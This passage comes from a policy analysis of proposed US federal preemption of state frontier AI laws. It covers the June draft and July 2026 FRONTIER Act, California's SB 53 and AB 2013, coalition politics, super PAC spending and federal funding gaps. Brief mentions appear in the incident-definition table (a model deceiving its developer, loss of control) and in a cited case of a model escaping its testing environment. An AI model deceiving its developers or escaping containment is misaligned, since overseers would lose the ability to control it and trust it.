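| Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act (chatbots) | Could go either way | Survives | Survives |

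The sponsors plainly meant to displace SB 53. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the June draft would "federalize" it along with the New York and Illinois laws. The safety framework is the easiest part of SB 53 to classify as development, because it explains how a company decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the draft's definition of development includes that decision.

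Other parts of SB 53 are harder to classify. California could argue that the exemption protects its rule on reporting loss of control when the model is already on the market, because the loss happened after deployment. It could even argue the same for its rule on risks from internal use, because the preemption section defines deployment as making a model available for use, without saying that the user must be outside the company. The text gives both arguments some support, but a court might still reject them because the sponsors wanted federal rules to replace the state ones.

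**AB 2013** requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Bullock and Trahan's office both say the June draft would preempt it, and Chilson concedes that parts of it arguably regulate model development. California could at least reply that the law covers data used to train an "AI system or service", as The CyberWire's *Policy Deep Dive* reports. But that wording probably would not prevent preemption, because choosing training data is so central to making a model.

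Even its sponsor, Trahan, read the draft as preempting more than the three frontier laws. AB 2013 is not a frontier safety law and applies to companies of every size. Trahan's office said the draft would exempt start-ups and open-source developers from AB 2013, and presented this as a benefit. The office also said the draft would preempt part of SB 942, a California law on labeling AI-generated images, audio and video, and have a federal agency write voluntary standards instead.

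**Idaho's chatbot law** is the hardest of the three for Bullock and the easiest for Chilson. According to Chilson, it requires companies that offer chatbots to the public to make certain disclosures, have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, protect minors and provide privacy tools. It also exempts a model's developer from liability when another company's chatbot breaks these rules.

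Bullock thinks training or fine-tuning may be the only way for companies to comply with laws like this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) goes further and says training a model differently is the only way to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm. Chilson lists other methods, including filters on a chatbot's output, instructions to the model, parental controls, and software that connects a user in crisis with help.

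Chilson has the better argument about Idaho, because a company can post a notice or write a crisis protocol without changing the model's weights. A law that required a result would be more vulnerable. Suppose a state made it illegal to offer a chatbot that ever encouraged suicide. Filters would catch many bad answers but not all of them, and a company could plausibly tell a court that only retraining would bring it close to compliance. Under Bullock's test, a stricter law that required a certain level of safety would therefore be easier to strike down than one that required only certain precautions.

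Some laws would be hard to place under either reading. Just Security asks how a court would classify a rule that developers must check training data for bias before releasing a model to consumers, and notes that some AI systems can now fine-tune themselves during use. The June draft partly settles this by treating fine-tuning as development of a new model. But much of what a self-tuning system does after release could then count as "development", which states could not regulate.

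### What the July clause changed

The July bill from the U.S. House of Representatives avoids most of this dispute because its preemption clause covers only catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and doesn't depend on the difference between development and deployment. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at closely related frontier laws and names the same three states.

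California's AB 2013 would probably survive, because the clause covers disclosures about a model's training only when they relate to catastrophic risk, and the training-data summaries that AB 2013 requires serve other purposes. Idaho's law would also be safer, because its main duties fall outside the three areas and the bill has a separate exception for laws that protect minors from harm by AI systems.

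SB 53 would lose its requirements to report incidents and publish a safety framework. It might keep the important requirement that a company follow its framework, because the July clause covers disclosing safety policies but not following them. California could argue that it may still punish a company for breaking a framework published under federal law. The company would answer that the duties to publish and follow a framework belong together and that federal officials should enforce both.

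The July clause is also unclear in places, most worryingly in its part on incident reports. The parts on disclosure and audits cover only catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks from frontier models. But the part on incidents covers reports to government about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and its examples include any "material failure of a safety mitigation". A state law that required the developer of a medical chatbot to report patient injuries could fit those words, even though it isn't a frontier safety law. This lends some support to the complaint by Americans for Responsible Innovation that the July clause might reach laws protecting patients and consumers.

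The state would have a decent defense, because the heading of that part refers to "frontier AI incident reporting" and the bill's purpose is to regulate frontier AI. Congress could settle the matter by limiting the wording to incidents involving frontier models.

An exception meant to protect state laws lets states regulate how companies deploy AI, "provided that no substantive obligations are imposed on developers" in model development, training, evaluation or release. A developer might argue that this condition forbids all such obligations, which would bring back something like the June clause. This argument is weak because the condition only limits an exception, and the main clause still covers just three subjects. But a company facing an expensive state rule would have good reason to try it.

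The bill also drops the June text's definition of a model as a set of weights. It refers instead to a 2020 statute that defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system and doesn't define a model separately. Chilson's distinction between models and systems would have less support in the July text. It would also matter less, because the July clause is limited by subject.

### What one-to-one preemption would require

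In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) proposes that Congress preempt state law only where it adopts a policy of its own. A federal bill that protected AI whistleblowers and required transparency from frontier developers, for example, could displace the matching sections of SB 53 and similar laws in other states, but it should not displace state rules on self-driving cars, since it would put nothing in their place. A more thorough federal system could justify broader preemption. Bullock accepts that Congress may sometimes want to remove state rules without replacing them, as it did with air fares in 1978, but he thinks it should do so only after deciding that nobody should regulate that subject. He suggests that even three years of preemption might be too long for AI and that two might work better.

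The June draft fails this test even on the sponsor's reading, because it would have freed smaller developers from California's training-data rule without imposing a federal equivalent on them. The July bill does much better, since it sets federal rules on all three subjects it bars states from regulating.

But a federal rule on the same subject may not cover the same companies, and the July bill would free some developers from the duty to publish a safety framework. Advocates who say they would accept one-to-one preemption should therefore specify whether Congress must match each subject or each duty that a company would lose. The July bill does not meet the second, stricter standard.

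Bullock predicted, without citing a survey, that most of the AI safety community would accept or tolerate clearly one-to-one preemption. He expected many child-safety advocates to come around too. The July bill is the closest thing to a test. Several critics of the June draft became friendlier, but the federal rules had also improved.

Americans for Responsible Innovation kept objecting, partly because it thought the wording was still too loose. That fits Bullock's condition that the sponsors clearly show that the preemption clause matches the federal rules. But the group also objected to the timing, and that objection would apply even if the match were perfect, so Bullock's prediction probably holds only if the sponsors fix the timing too.

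## What would a deal cost safety advocates among their allies?

AI safety groups defeated the 2025 moratorium together with unions, parents, state officials and religious groups, most of whom cared more about chatbots, jobs or fraud than about catastrophic risk. If safety advocates accepted a deal that gave up the state laws those allies support, they might have to fight the next attempt at preemption without them.

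### Who defeated the moratorium, and why

Axios (2025) reported after the vote that the opponents included governors and attorneys general from both parties, conservative commentators, faith groups, unions and more than 100 organizations that work for consumers and children. The Markup (2025) named the Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals among them. The 260 state lawmakers who wrote to Congress included 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption*.

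Child-safety groups wanted to keep state laws on chatbots and deepfakes. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, objected in its *Statement on U.S. Senate Vote Against 10-Year AI Safety Law Ban* that the ban would have restricted states "while offering nothing in return at the federal level". Conservative family groups such as the Institute for Family Studies campaigned alongside them for largely the same reasons.

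The unions' reasons varied by occupation. In a letter to senators, the AFL-CIO (2025), the main US union federation, and more than 30 other labor organizations described nurses whose schedules and patient assignments depend on secret algorithms, performers whose likenesses companies copy, warehouse workers under constant surveillance, and hiring software that discriminates. None of these complaints is specifically about frontier models.

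State lawmakers and attorneys general were defending their own powers. Forty attorneys general opposed the moratorium, and 36 opposed the attempt to put preemption in the defense bill in November 2025, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025).

Safety groups wanted to protect the frontier bills then pending in California and New York, but they often based their arguments on their allies' concerns. When the moratorium failed, MacKenzie wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) that it had threatened children's online safety laws, protections for artists and consumer safeguards (*Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*). Encode worked with Demand Progress and the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, to track senators' votes.

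Senators Cruz and Blackburn tried to win over part of this coalition by exempting laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. The attempt failed because the exemptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. ARI and Common Sense Media objected, in statements collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Calemine (2025), writing for the AFL-CIO, thought the compromise was worse than the original in one way, because it applied the same test to common-law claims such as fraud and negligence. The coalition held together, but nobody had offered its members exemptions they could rely on.

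The moratorium threatened nearly every AI-specific state law, so all these groups had something to lose. The two 2026 offers would have spread the losses much less evenly.

| Group | What it could lose under the June draft | What it could lose under the July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Child-safety groups | Chatbot laws that companies can obey only by retraining a model | Little, since the bill has an exception for laws protecting minors |
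| Unions | Rules on how companies train hiring or driving models | Little, unless courts read the incident-reporting clause broadly |
| Artists | Rules on training data, such as California's AB 2013 | Little |
| State lawmakers | Power over model development, for three years | Power over catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, permanently |
| Attorneys general | Enforcement of state laws on model development | Enforcement of most state frontier rules |
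| AI safety groups | The state frontier laws, in exchange for federal rules | Most of the same laws, in exchange for stronger federal powers |

### The case for staying loyal

Safety groups have expertise and some wealthy donors, but they cannot match their allies' numbers. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) represents 1.8 million people. During the moratorium fight, campaigns by Demand Progress led more than 100,000 people to contact Congress about AI policy. If safety advocates accepted preemption of the state laws these groups support in exchange for federal audits, they might have no allies left to help defend the audits.

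Safety groups would have needed that help soon under the June draft, because its preemption and audits both expired after three years. They would have had to ask Congress to renew the audits, while their former allies would have wanted the preemption to lapse. An industry that disliked the audits could have exploited the split.

A letter from the Tech Oversight Project (2026) and nearly 50 other organizations suggests how allies might react to a deal. The groups wrote to Representative Trahan on May 21, 2026, while she was negotiating with Obernolte, and urged her to walk away. They said helping the industry limit states' powers would "irrevocably mar" her record on digital safety, and reminded her that bereaved parents and young activists had trusted her as a leader. They also asked her to promise publicly not to support any federal AI bill that preempted state law.

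Encode and the Future of Life Institute both signed, so they were asking Trahan to refuse even a narrow trade. Their allies could reasonably hold them to the same standard.

### Leicht's reply

Anton Leicht accepts that a deal would harm safety advocates' relations with their allies. If talks became public and then collapsed, safety groups would have angered their coalition allies and gained nothing. He therefore wanted groups with fewer ties to the coalition to start the talks in private. But he thinks safety advocates overestimate what the coalition gives them in return for their loyalty.

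Leicht argues that it was easy to unite unions and child-safety groups against a moratorium that threatened everyone's favorite policy, but it is much harder to get them to support a particular new law. An organization worried about jobs has little reason to back a bill on frontier risk when it could ask for a bill on jobs. He also thinks most laws on jobs or child safety do nothing about catastrophic risk, because legislators can respond to public anger with weak rules that companies easily avoid.

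Safety advocates might hope to add their own provisions to a popular bill. For example, a child-safety law could give CAISI more power, or a law on jobs could require developers to be more open about their work. Leicht expects these provisions to be among the first cut. If the industry or a wavering legislator demanded their removal, the bill's main supporters would have to risk their own priorities to keep the safety provisions.

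He thinks political money makes this worse. Leading the Future, the industry-backed political committee, may be unable to stop a child-safety bill that voters care about, but it could get a frontier clause removed from the bill. Child-safety groups might start leaving AI safety advocates out of meetings to avoid attracting the committee's attention.

Some evidence supports Leicht. In spring 2026, the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* asked for a federal law focused on workers' rights and livelihoods. The Future of Life Institute added its name after the organizers had sent the letter to Congress. The institute was therefore joining a campaign whose demands labor had already set, which is roughly the junior role Leicht warned about.

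But Leicht's prediction about positive legislation looks too pessimistic. Economic Security California Action, whose main interest is economic power, helped sponsor SB 53. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 almost unanimously, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 was also a standalone frontier safety bill rather than a clause attached to something more popular. That bill has not become law, so Leicht could still be right about Congress.

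His argument is also better at explaining why allies won't help pass frontier laws than why safety groups don't need their help to defend existing laws. The coalition stopped preemption twice in 2025. A federal transparency law would need defenders too, because a later Congress could weaken its rules and leave the preemption in place.

### What if the allies made a deal first?

The White House offer of June 2026 would have put the loss on safety advocates instead, by trading away state AI laws for other groups' priorities. Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* that Senator Blackburn was leading work on a package that would block state AI regulation for three years and enact the Kids Online Safety Act, protections against unauthorized digital replicas, and age verification. Safety advocates would have lost SB 53 and received no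 frontier rules in return.

Blackburn had more or less set this condition a year earlier. Project Liberty's newsletter quoted her as saying that until Congress passed the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy law, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". Bereaved parents who also opposed the moratorium wrote in *Last week, the Senate helped American families protect their kids online* that they valued the states' power to regulate AI "in the absence of any federal legislation". Parents who hold this view might accept preemption once Congress has passed a strong enough children's law.

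However, the main child-safety groups might not have accepted. Eight days after Stan's report, Common Sense Media and the other signers of the June letter demanded far stronger federal protections before Congress displaced any state law. The letter was about the Great American AI Act, but the same condition would rule out the White House offer. Child-safety advocates also had reason to worry about what they would get, since the House version of the Kids Online Safety Act lacked the legal duty of care at the center of the Senate bill.

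Congress did not enact the package, so these groups never had to choose between a strong children's law and their allies' state laws. Still, the offer weakens any simple appeal to loyalty, because safety advocates who turn down a good frontier deal for their allies' sake have no guarantee that those allies would do the same for them. The offer also gives safety advocates a reason to keep the coalition together, since either half could be left with nothing if the other settled first.

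### Reactions to the June draft and the July bill

The presidents of the AFT and the flight attendants' union gave the June draft a "hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, calling it a giveaway to the AI industry. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, told the Washington Examiner that the draft traded away child-safety, civil rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", and a House Democratic commission rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

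State lawmakers organized across party lines again. Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the 203 legislators who wrote to Congress, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from Moore's office.

More than 130 groups signed the letter that Common Sense Media joined, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). Check My Ads and the other signatories worried about laws that had little to do with frontier safety, such as Tennessee's protections for artists' voices and requirements in Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas and Kentucky that a self-driving system be able to stop safely if it fails. They also argued that preemption "does not have to win in court to win", because a state attorney general with a small budget might drop a case rather than spend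 years fighting a rich company.

This last argument is why the draft's exemption for deployed products did not reassure them. A state might be right about the exemption and still decide it could not afford to prove it in court. The narrower July clause would give companies fewer opportunities to bring such lawsuits.

The wider coalition's view of the July bill is harder to determine. The bill's known supporters were mostly AI policy groups, auditing organizations and think tanks. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, is the clearest example of a critic from outside AI safety that came to support it. ARI still feared for laws protecting patients and consumers, which suggests that the narrower clause had not resolved its allies' concerns either.

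Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI changed their tone after signing firm statements against preemption. Encode asked Trahan to refuse any preemptive deal, then welcomed the July bill nine weeks later. The Alliance signed the June letter against a federal ceiling, and five weeks later its policy manager, Caleb Knapp, praised the July bill, which contained one. Neither group said it accepted the bill's preemption clause, so they had not broken their word. But an ally who took the earlier letters literally might have expected them to oppose the bill.

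Representative Scott Peters, a sponsor of both versions, said he had backed the first draft to develop a better one and credited civil society advocates with helping to improve it, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. His statement is consistent with public opposition and private negotiation both having helped. Safety groups may therefore have gained from their allies' refusal to compromise, even while working with the sponsors.

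### What the polling can tell us

Claims that voters oppose preemption rest on thin evidence. Common Sense Media said in July 2025 that nearly three-quarters of Americans wanted both the states and the federal government to make sure technology used by families was safe. Its statement did not include a sample size or the question wording. The union leaders who rejected the June draft cited polls in which large majorities called AI regulation urgent, but someone can consider regulation urgent and still prefer a single federal law.

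Neither claim measures support for a trade. A useful poll would describe the federal rules and the state laws people would lose. It would also include separate questions on broad and frontier-only preemption, since people could answer very differently about a ban on all state AI laws than about a federal replacement for SB 53.

### Would frontier-only preemption end the conflict?

A preemption clause limited to frontier safety would remove the worst part of the conflict, because safety groups would mainly be giving up laws they had won themselves. It could also meet the condition in the June letter if the federal frontier rules were far stronger than the state ones. Unions and child-safety groups could keep pursuing their own state laws and would have much less reason to call the deal a betrayal.

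Some allies would still object on principle. Tech Oversight Project's *Preemption Poison Pills, Big Tech's Failing LGBTQ+ Safety Record* describes the coalition's shared message as a refusal to let Congress block state AI laws "no matter what else is in the bill". State lawmakers would also permanently lose some of their powers, even if the preemption clause barely affected chatbots or hiring.

Allies would also worry that once federal law protected frontier safety, safety groups would have less at stake if Congress tried to preempt everything else. Developers could accept the frontier deal and then push to preempt the chatbot and employment laws, against a smaller coalition. Safety groups could promise to keep fighting broader preemption, but their allies would have to trust them to spend money and political favors on laws that do little for frontier safety.

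The sponsors could ease this worry by listing the kinds of state law the bill would not preempt and limiting its incident-reporting clause to frontier models. Safety groups could help by asking for those changes before endorsing a deal and by telling their allies about the talks early. Leicht's advice to keep negotiations private limits the damage if a deal fails, but it could increase the damage if one succeeds, since allies would learn the terms only after others had settled them.

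## Do enacted state laws give advocates reason to wait for a better offer?

Safety advocates who turn down a federal bill still have the California, New York and Illinois laws to fall back on. They can also bargain with those laws, because developers would like Congress to replace them. Between May 2025 and early December 2026, the offers went from a ten-year ban with nothing in return to three bills that leave stronger state laws alone. Refusing appears to have helped advocates get better offers, but state laws explain only part of the improvement, and Congress has not enacted any of the offers.

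### How a state law creates bargaining power

Before California enacted SB 53, a developer lost little if talks in Congress failed, because it could carry on without frontier rules. Now, if talks fail, it faces three sets of reporting duties and, from 2028, an audit in Illinois. The developer therefore has a reason to offer something in exchange for a federal replacement, and advocates can refuse a poor offer without losing much.

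Laws that states have not yet passed are a larger threat to developers than the enacted ones. The three frontier laws share so much text that obeying all of them costs little more than obeying one. But The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* describes similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and CSIS finds that Michigan's would require outside evaluations, as the Illinois law does. A federal ceiling is worth more to a developer that fears further state laws.

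That fear can also backfire. According to The New Republic, the spread of state rules made congressional Republicans more determined to override them, and a draft of Trump's 2025 executive order called SB 53 a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law". State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said of the preemption campaign that "it keeps coming back". Advocates who refused to deal in 2025 were betting that every such attempt would fail. They won, but the bet was riskier than the 99–1 Senate vote suggests, since Senator Blackburn had agreed to a five-year ban only days earlier.

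State laws also give Congress text to copy. The July FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives, for example, takes its definition of a critical safety incident largely from SB 53:

| Kind of incident | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone steals or tampers with them, and death or injury results | Someone accesses, changes or takes them without authorization, even if nobody is hurt |
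| Catastrophic risk | It materializes and does harm | Same |
| Loss of control | Death or injury results | Any loss of control of a frontier model |
| Deception of the developer | Happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Same |

The four parts of the definition come in the same order as California's, but the federal sponsors dropped the requirement of death or injury from two of them, so developers would have to report many more near misses. The sponsors also shortened the deadline from California's 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours in the July bill, the same as in New York and Illinois. A 2025 deal that turned SB 53 into federal law unchanged would have locked in the 15-day deadline and the narrower definition.

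A state proposal can be useful even if it fails. Virginia legislators considered licensing private auditors but settled for a study, and the June draft proposed a similar licensing system, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

But advocates can bargain only with duties that states have imposed. CSIS found that legislators removed mandatory outside evaluations from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before the governors signed them. Until Illinois acted, advocates could not offer developers relief from state audits in exchange for accepting federal ones.

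### What improved the offers?

The White House offered no frontier transparency rules in March 2026, even though SB 53 was in force by then and New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act. This suggests that state laws alone are not enough to bring better offers.

| Offer | State frontier laws signed by then | What else had changed | How the offer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | None | – | No federal rules |
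| White House framework, March 2026 | California, New York | The moratorium had failed | Still no frontier rules |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Same, with an Illinois bill awaiting signature | Anthropic had announced Mythos | First substantial frontier rules |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | California, New York, Illinois | Many groups had attacked the June draft | Narrower preemption and emergency powers |
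| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Same | Alarm about AI had grown, and Democrats had won the midterms | Stronger state laws survive |

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, because of what hackers might do with it. Bullock dates a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate to that announcement, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was considering an order to allow the release of such models only "after they've been proven safe". The order issued in June only let companies volunteer their models for testing, CSIS reports. White House officials did change their minds because of Mythos, but by less than Hassett's remark suggested.

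The sponsors of the June draft borrowed much of it from state laws, so Mythos doesn't explain the form it took. Representative Houchin, one of the Republican cosponsors, warned against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in a June statement included in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. In July she also cited a model's escape from its developer's testing environment as a reason to act. Such dangers probably made a federal law more urgent, while the state laws gave Republicans something to gain from it.

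The July improvements came only seven weeks after the June draft, too soon for new state laws to have made much difference. Criticism of the draft better explains them. Trahan had signaled that she was willing to change it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026), and the July clause answered the main complaint of critics such as Public Knowledge. This is good evidence that refusing a particular offer can lead to a better one, but weaker evidence for holding out over several years, because the critics kept talking to the sponsors and got a better bill within two months.

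The causes of the November change are harder to separate. By September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Then Democrats won the midterms, and Trahan published her revision 16 days later. From January her party will decide which bills reach the House floor, so she needs Obernolte less than she did in July.

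State law probably mattered least for this last concession, the largest. No state had enacted another frontier law since July. Newsom released his recommendations for tougher rules on November 18, but Trahan's summary came out the next day, so she is very unlikely to have written it in response. She might have expected similar recommendations, since Newsom had ordered new safety rules in September.

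### Leicht's case against waiting

In 2025, Leicht predicted that safety advocates would get worse terms if they waited. He thought they were mistaking gains against their old opponents, who want fast AI development with few rules, for growing influence overall. He expected that as ordinary people noticed AI, politicians would respond to fears about jobs and children, and neither camp would have much influence. He also doubted that "warning shots", alarming events short of a catastrophe, would do enough to help frontier policy.

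He did not have much hope for the midterms either. Even if Democrats won, he expected a partisan bill to fail in the Senate. The new Congress would not meet until January 2027, by which time developers would have trained much stronger models and the campaign would have made AI a more partisan issue.

Leicht worried most about Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that began with about $100 million. Super PACs may spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. He thought the network might get its way without spending much of this money. Its staff could call congressional offices, mention their budget for attack ads, and read out a list of safety groups to avoid. A lawmaker would have little reason to risk an ugly primary over an issue few voters cared about. Safety donors could defend some lawmakers but not all, and he thought the donors' money had better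 uses.

He was largely right about what voters would notice. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centers also helped shape key races. Data centers use a lot of land and power, but voting against one does not address the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon.

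His prediction that this attention would push frontier safety aside looks wrong so far. Congress had more serious frontier bills after the election than before it, and Mythos had roughly the effect he doubted a warning shot could have. Anger about data centers may even have helped by making it politically safer to regulate AI companies in general.

Leicht can still fairly reply that none of these bills is law. If Congress had passed a modest deal in 2025, federal rules might already be in force. But nobody in power had offered one. Faulting advocates for waiting assumes they could have persuaded Republicans who were then trying to get preemption without giving anything in return.

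Nathan Calvin of Encode, who opposed the 2025 moratorium, told The New Republic that some companies were trying to grow so fast that they would be too entrenched to regulate by the time the public demanded it. That is a reason to pass rules early, though state rules would also serve this purpose.

### What the political committees achieved

Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races in the 2026 elections. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors.

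Its main opponent is Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave that network $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections.

The table combines results from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI money | Result |
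|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First spent about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million for Republican Darline Graham, though White counts $4.1 million in AI money | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future spent $509,000 for Republican Laurie Buckhout in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger AI rules, later spent $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
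| Colorado 8th District | Public First spent $600,000 against Republican Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First spent $960,000 for Republican Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First spent $263,000 for Republican Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won in November |

Leading the Future got the result it wanted in New York when Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, lost. A state legislator thinking of sponsoring a similar law might take his defeat as a warning. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the spending did not elect an opponent of regulation. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

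The New York race also counts both for and against Leicht's view of safety money. Public First outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one, so safety donors could more than match the industry in at least one contest. But they spent about $15 million on a candidate who lost, and they could not have afforded to do the same for dozens of other candidates.

After the primaries, the industry's committees became cautious. Sledge found that by late October, AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) points out that crypto super PACs, whose methods Leading the Future imitated, give small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. This rewards friendly politicians and makes the committees look powerful, so their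 overall win rates are poor evidence of their influence.

Democrats did well across the country, and most Republicans supported by either side of the AI fight lost, so the losses in close races don't prove that voters were punishing AI money. South Carolina is slightly stronger evidence, because the winner, Annie Andrews, attacked her opponent as "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had concluded by October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working, and that Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million.

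Private threats of the kind Leicht feared would not appear in campaign finance records, and they may have led some offices to avoid safety groups. Even so, members of both parties sponsored strong bills. The threat could return, since Hashim and colleagues expect AI campaign spending in 2028 to far exceed what the committees spent in the midterms.

### Can a bill without preemption become law?

In July, Trahan told developers that the FRONTIER Act would give them "a single, clear national standard to build on", in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. Her November revision removes that single standard, so developers would have to follow new federal rules on top of the state ones. It also would not bring Republicans who want to stop state regulation any closer to that goal.

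Obernolte has not accepted this. He said in July that Congress had to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation", and he presented uniform national rules as part of the answer. Trahan says the two are still talking, so he could still ask for some preemption back. The White House included preemption in both of its 2026 legislative proposals, and its recent voluntary agreements with developers do not commit Trump to sign a bill without it.

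The industry is divided. Amodei has promised to support federal law mainly as a floor, while OpenAI wants national rules to replace differing state ones. Hashim and colleagues report that Altman and Brockman have since called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". This is a notable change of tone from a major donor to Leading the Future, but supporting federal safety standards is compatible with wanting them to override California's.

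The votes are also a problem. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the July bill as still in committee in September, and Republicans run the House until January 3. From then on, Democrats will set the agenda in both chambers, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, so they will almost certainly need Republican support. Leicht's warning about partisan bills still applies, since the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican sponsor and the other two frontier bills have none.

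A bill without preemption would still give the other side something:

- **A fixed procedure.** The administration already restricts some models, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect put its current approach into law. A developer might prefer written grounds and deadlines to another improvised order like the one against Anthropic in June.
- **Less duplication.** All three state laws let the state accept an equivalent federal standard in place of some of its own duties. Developers could therefore avoid some overlap without preemption, but only if each state agreed.
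- **Political cover.** Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran argues that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast. But a Republican could offer voters those safeguards in a bill that also preempts state law.

These benefits might win over a few Republicans, but probably not enough to pass a bill over Trump's objections. Unless another alarming incident changes the politics, any bill he signs is likely to contain some preemption. In that case, the three current proposals are best seen as an opening position that advocates could use to get better terms than July's, such as keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

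Holding out for those terms means more time without federal rules, which matters more the sooner dangerous systems arrive. If California legislators pass Newsom's stricter rules in 2027, while advocates are waiting, developers will have more reason to make concessions in exchange for federal preemption. But Republicans will also have better evidence that state laws form a patchwork, and may be less willing to settle for narrow preemption.

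## Can the federal government be trusted to carry out its side?

The June draft and the July FRONTIER Act would both have taken powers from the states on the day they became law, while federal officials would have spent years building the replacement. An advocate weighing such a deal has to guess how well Congress and the Commerce Department would keep their promises.

Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, developers would have some duties even if officials did nothing, including model reports, safety frameworks and yearly compliance audits. If officials neglected the law, large developers would therefore have roughly the duties that SB 53 and the Illinois law already impose, but with a year's gap and perhaps nobody to enforce them.

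The federal provisions that improve on state law depend on officials to set minimum requirements for frameworks, license the auditors who judge whether safeguards are adequate, and issue emergency orders. Even ordinary incident reporting requires some federal work, because developers file reports through a system that the department has 180 days to set up.

| What the federal side needs | June draft | July bill |
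|---|---|---|
| Money | $100 million a year authorized; fees can cover the whole system | None authorized; fees cover only a company register |
| Minimum requirements for frameworks | Optional | Required within 180 days |
| Rules for licensing auditors | Required, with no deadline | Required within 180 days |
| Audits of whether safeguards are adequate | Start after one year, whether or not anyone has a license | Start a year after the first auditor with capacity gets a license |
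| Rules that let state attorneys general take part | Optional | Optional |
| End date | Three years | None |

### Money and a permanent home

Congress might never provide the money that the June U.S. House draft authorizes. CAISI would have some protection, because it could spend the fees it collects without another vote. But it would need staff and money to set those fees, which requires a formal rulemaking with public comment.

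The July bill is weaker on funding. It authorizes no money, and its only fees pay for a register of large developers. Unless Congress gave it more, the department would have to use its existing budget to license auditors and write safety requirements. A later Congress could therefore keep the system from working by withholding money, without repealing the law, and the limits on the states would stay in force.

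CAISI's position is also fragile. Congress has never formally authorized it, FedScoop reports, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it its current name and mission in June 2025. The June draft would put CAISI into law and let it pay technical experts as much as the vice president earns. But that legal basis would expire after three years, which would make some good candidates hesitate to join. CAISI could also go without a director for the first five months, leaving about seven months to write the licensing rules and approve auditors before large developers had to hire one.

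### Rules that arrive late or not at all

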